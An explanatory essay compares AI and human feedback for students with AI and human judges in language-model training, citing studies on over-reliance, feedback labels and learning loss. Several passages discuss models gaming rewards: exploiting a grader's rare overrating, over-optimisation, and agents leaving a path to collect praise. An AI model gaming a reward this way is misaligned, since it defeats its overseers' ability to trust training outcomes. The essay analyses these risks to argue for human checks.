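Over-reliance is a good example. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed education experts a piece of student work with a wrong mark, attributed to either an AI or a person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the work deserved either 8 or 2 out of 10, but the suggested mark was 5, and the teachers then gave their own marks. When the 5 was too low, their marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought the suggestion came from an AI rather than a person. When it was too high, the supposed source made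 no difference. The trial compared two sources of bad advice, so it can't show how the teachers would have marked without any advice. But the results fit those of Jain and colleagues, whose fact-checkers often followed the AI's verdict when it was wrong.

Clear rubrics also help in both settings, and so does a second judge who makes different errors from the first. But the comparison is much weaker for the students and AI models that receive the judgement.

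### Feedback that a learner can ignore

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from earlier research on people. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. But performance fell in more than a third of the results, and neither chance nor the difference between positive and negative feedback could explain this.

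As Borges and colleagues summarise their theory, feedback can direct people's attention to the details of a task, the task as a whole, or what they are doing while they work on it. A student who reads that his argument is careless might check the argument, or might dwell on whether he is a careless person.

A student might also do nothing with AI feedback. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compares three ways of offering students AI help with their drafts. When the help was optional, students sought it for only 1% of drafts. When AI comments were a fixed step, students usually went straight on to assess their own work, and only about 18% of the moves from the comments led directly to editing. When students were asked to select suggestions to act on, they did so for 63% of drafts. AI supplied the help in all three cases, so the steps around it evidently matter a great deal.

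A model in training can't decide to ignore a reward, even an undeserved one. (A model that reads a critic's comments before revising an answer can still reject them, so this is a fact about training and not about every use of feedback.)

People who are used to teaching other people can misjudge this difference. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) discusses research by Ho and others in which people's corrections misled virtual agents. The people seemed to use feedback to communicate what they wanted, while the agents learned from it as a reward. If someone praised a child for returning to a path, she would understand that she should stay on it. An agent might instead learn to step off the path repeatedly, because each return earns more praise.

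Replacing a teacher's comments on drafts with AI feedback is less risky than replacing human judgement in AI training, because a student can ignore a bad comment. Students may also ignore good comments, so a teacher's time may be better spent getting them to use the comments than checking every one. In training, a mistake that the AI judge makes consistently will affect the model unless somebody finds it, which favours using AI feedback alongside human judgement.

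### Whose name is on the feedback

When researchers show students the same feedback under different labels, an AI label often lowers students' opinion of the source. In a trial with 173 university students, *Quality counts?* found that they trusted a provider labelled as a language model less than one labelled as an educator, though they rated good feedback above poor feedback under either label. *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, a trial with 282 American college students, suggests one reason, which is that students see a human label as a sign of more investment. Nazaretsky (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, reports that students rated AI feedback lower once they knew where it came from.

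Some of a teacher's advantage may come from students knowing that the feedback is from a teacher. *Teacher, Peer, or AI?* describes a field experiment with 90 students that hid the source of the feedback. The students found the teacher's feedback less fair and harder to accept than feedback from classmates or an AI.

These opinions have less effect on what students do. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) cites an earlier trial by Lipnevich and Smith, in which students' performance hardly depended on whether they thought an instructor or a computer had commented on their essays. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025), 273 trainee teachers each received one comment on a faulty learning goal for a mathematics lesson and had to guess whether an expert, a fellow student or an AI had written it. They recognised AI comments only 36% of the time,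 barely better than chance. They rated AI comments higher when they took them for human ones, but the quality of the comment predicted how much of the advice they used, and their beliefs about its source didn't.

*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) did find a difference in behaviour. The researchers gave 148 people an online coding tutorial with feedback from the same language model. Some participants knew the feedback came from an AI, and others were told it came from a teaching assistant. Those who believed it came from a teaching assistant spent more time on the work than people who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI (*d* = 0.61), but the result missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes.

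However, 23 of the 50 people in the teaching-assistant group didn't believe the label. They spent less time (*d* = 0.70) and wrote simpler code than people who knew they were getting AI feedback. Participants weren't randomly assigned to believe or doubt the label, so these comparisons may reflect other differences between them. The effects for believers and doubters are similar in size and opposite in direction, so if both are real, the false label may have had no benefit on average.

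A human presence doesn't suit every student either. Vu and colleagues had the same person tutor 27 computer science students twice, once posing as an AI. Students often doubted that an AI could really care about them. Labelling the tutor as human motivated some of them to work harder, but made others anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions.

In education, all this weakly favours using AI to supplement teachers' feedback rather than replace it, provided the teacher's part is real enough for students to believe in it. It is not a reason to use human raters in AI training, because the reward is a number that doesn't identify who gave it. Having teachers review AI marks also carries a possible risk. In the Greek trial, teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark when it was labelled as AI-generated, even though the same label makes students more sceptical of feedback.

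### Thirteen essays or a hundred thousand answers

The trainee teachers in Jacobsen and colleagues' programme typically got written feedback on their lesson plans once in a four-week placement. Lu and colleagues' economics students wrote two essays in a semester, and Karjus and colleagues' students wrote thirteen.

Suppose an AI grader greatly overrates a kind of answer that appears once in every 1,000. A student who hands in 13 essays has about a 1.3% chance of benefiting from the error, and probably wouldn't know why the mark was so high. A model that writes 100,000 answers in training would produce about 100 of that kind even if training didn't change how often it wrote them. In practice, over-optimisation would make them increasingly common.

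One class is therefore unlikely to discover and exploit a flaw in an AI that comments on its drafts. In a national exam, however, students and coaches can pool what they learn over many years. If a machine marks alone, they have a fixed target, as the advice to pad essays with long words shows. Because more encounters give more chances to exploit a flaw, the case for human checks is stronger in large exams. It is stronger still in training, where people need to keep checking as the model changes.

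### When better work means less learning

A teacher wants students to be able to do the work without help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether AI help with practice problems develops that ability. The experiment ran in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Nearly 1,000 students were divided into three groups. One used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning, and the third had no AI. Both tools used GPT-4.

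Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. If students without AI had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, those with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 afterwards.

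Students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. FutureEd cites *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

The Turkish trial didn't compare AI with human tutors, so it doesn't show that human teachers are better. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm through different instructions, without adding a person. AI feedback that supplements human judgement can also improve students' work without improving what they know, as FeedbackWriter's better revisions and unchanged quiz scores suggest. Because of this, it is better to leave the thinking to the student, whether the help comes from a person or an AI, and schools have to test students without help.

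A student who copies a finished solution may learn almost nothing from it, but a model trained on finished solutions becomes more likely to write good ones unaided. Sharma and colleagues' models improved a great deal just by imitating GPT-4. Developers want good answers to new questions and have no separate reason to make the model work out the training solutions itself, so they can choose whichever judge, or mixture of judges, produces the best model.

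### What the judge knows, learns and answers for

Unlike a teacher, who usually knows more than the student, a rater may know less than the model. A less capable judge can still help. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, models trained on a weak language model's preference labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better. With the same weak judge, results improved as the trained model grew from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. But a judge can't discourage a kind of mistake it never notices, and the trained models were small by current standards.

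The gap in knowledge is therefore a reason for schools to keep the teacher, provided she actually checks the AI's work, and for developers to let AI do more of the judging, as a critic or in place of some raters. It doesn't justify replacing human raters completely, because an AI judge may share the trained model's mistakes.

Teachers also learn from marking. After thirty essays, a teacher may realise that half the class confuses demand with quantity demanded, and change the next lesson. An AI could send her a summary, but she would have to trust that it had looked for the right things. AI assistance may, however, train the marker as well as the student. The teaching assistants in Lu and colleagues' study said that AI suggestions had helped them find errors they had overlooked, understand the rubric and phrase their comments.

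That is the assistants' own impression, though, not a test of how well they mark without the tool. Glessmer (2026), commenting on similar research, notes that assistants are human learners too and asks why they should react to AI feedback differently from students. By the same reasoning, an assistant who always starts from the AI's draft might become worse at marking alone, as the students with GPT Base became worse at mathematics. The fact-checking experiments showed that raters also learn from practice, but what they learn normally reaches the model only through their labels.

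Finally, someone has to answer for a student's mark if the student appeals. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act puts teachers in charge of using high-risk AI safely in their classes. A model can't appeal against a reward, but the developer has to answer for how the finished chatbot behaves. That is a reason for people to control its release, but not for a person to give each of 92,000 labels.

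The table shows what each difference favours. "Either" means that it gives no general reason to prefer a supplement or replacement.

| Difference | Students | Models in training |
|---|---|---|
| Can the learner ignore feedback? | Replacement, for comments on drafts | Supplement |
| Does the source's name matter? | Supplement, weakly | Either |
| How often does the learner meet the judge? | Replacement in one class; supplement in large exams | Supplement, throughout training |
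| What is the aim? | Either, if the student does the thinking | Either, if the answers are good |
| Does the human judge know more? | Supplement | More judging by AI |
| Does the marker learn from marking? | Supplement, on thin evidence | Either |
| Who answers for the judgement? | Supplement, for marks that count | Either for labels; people for release |

### Can both be treated as measurement?

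A statistician could object that these are only differences of degree. Every piece of work has some true quality, and every judge gives

score = true quality + bias + random error.

Teachers, raters and AI judges differ in how large their errors are and how much they cost. A student who uses half of the comments has a response of 0.5, while a model in training has a response close to 1. The response changes slightly depending on whose name is on the feedback. Coaching closes part of the gap between thirteen answers and a hundred thousand. On this view, people should use the same calculation everywhere, with different numbers, to decide whether AI feedback should supplement human judgement or replace it.

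The objection is largely right about measuring finished work. A random sample of human verdicts can correct an AI judge's average, whether an exam board is comparing schools or a developer is comparing chatbots. The objection doesn't hold for individual marks, because the correction leaves them unchanged.

Feedback is harder to fit into this scheme. If a learner's response always lay between 0 and 1, an accurate comment could at worst do nothing. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback often lowered performance, although some of it may have been inaccurate. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence that accurate help can do harm. GPT Base could be wrong too, but Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to students using it as a "crutch". A student who copies a complete and correct solution can learn less than one who got no help, even though the solution contains no measurement error.

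Accuracy can mislead a developer as well, since Google's less accurate reward models trained equally good chatbots. The developer can still solve this with better measurement, by checking the reward model on answers that the trained chatbot writes. But a teacher can measure an essay accurately and still not know how much of the next one to leave to the student.

The statistician could reply that the true quality to measure is what the student can later do alone. That is a sensible goal, but measuring it requires trials with students that compare the effects of different kinds of help. Results from AI training can't replace these trials, because a model can learn from finished answers that would leave a student no better off.
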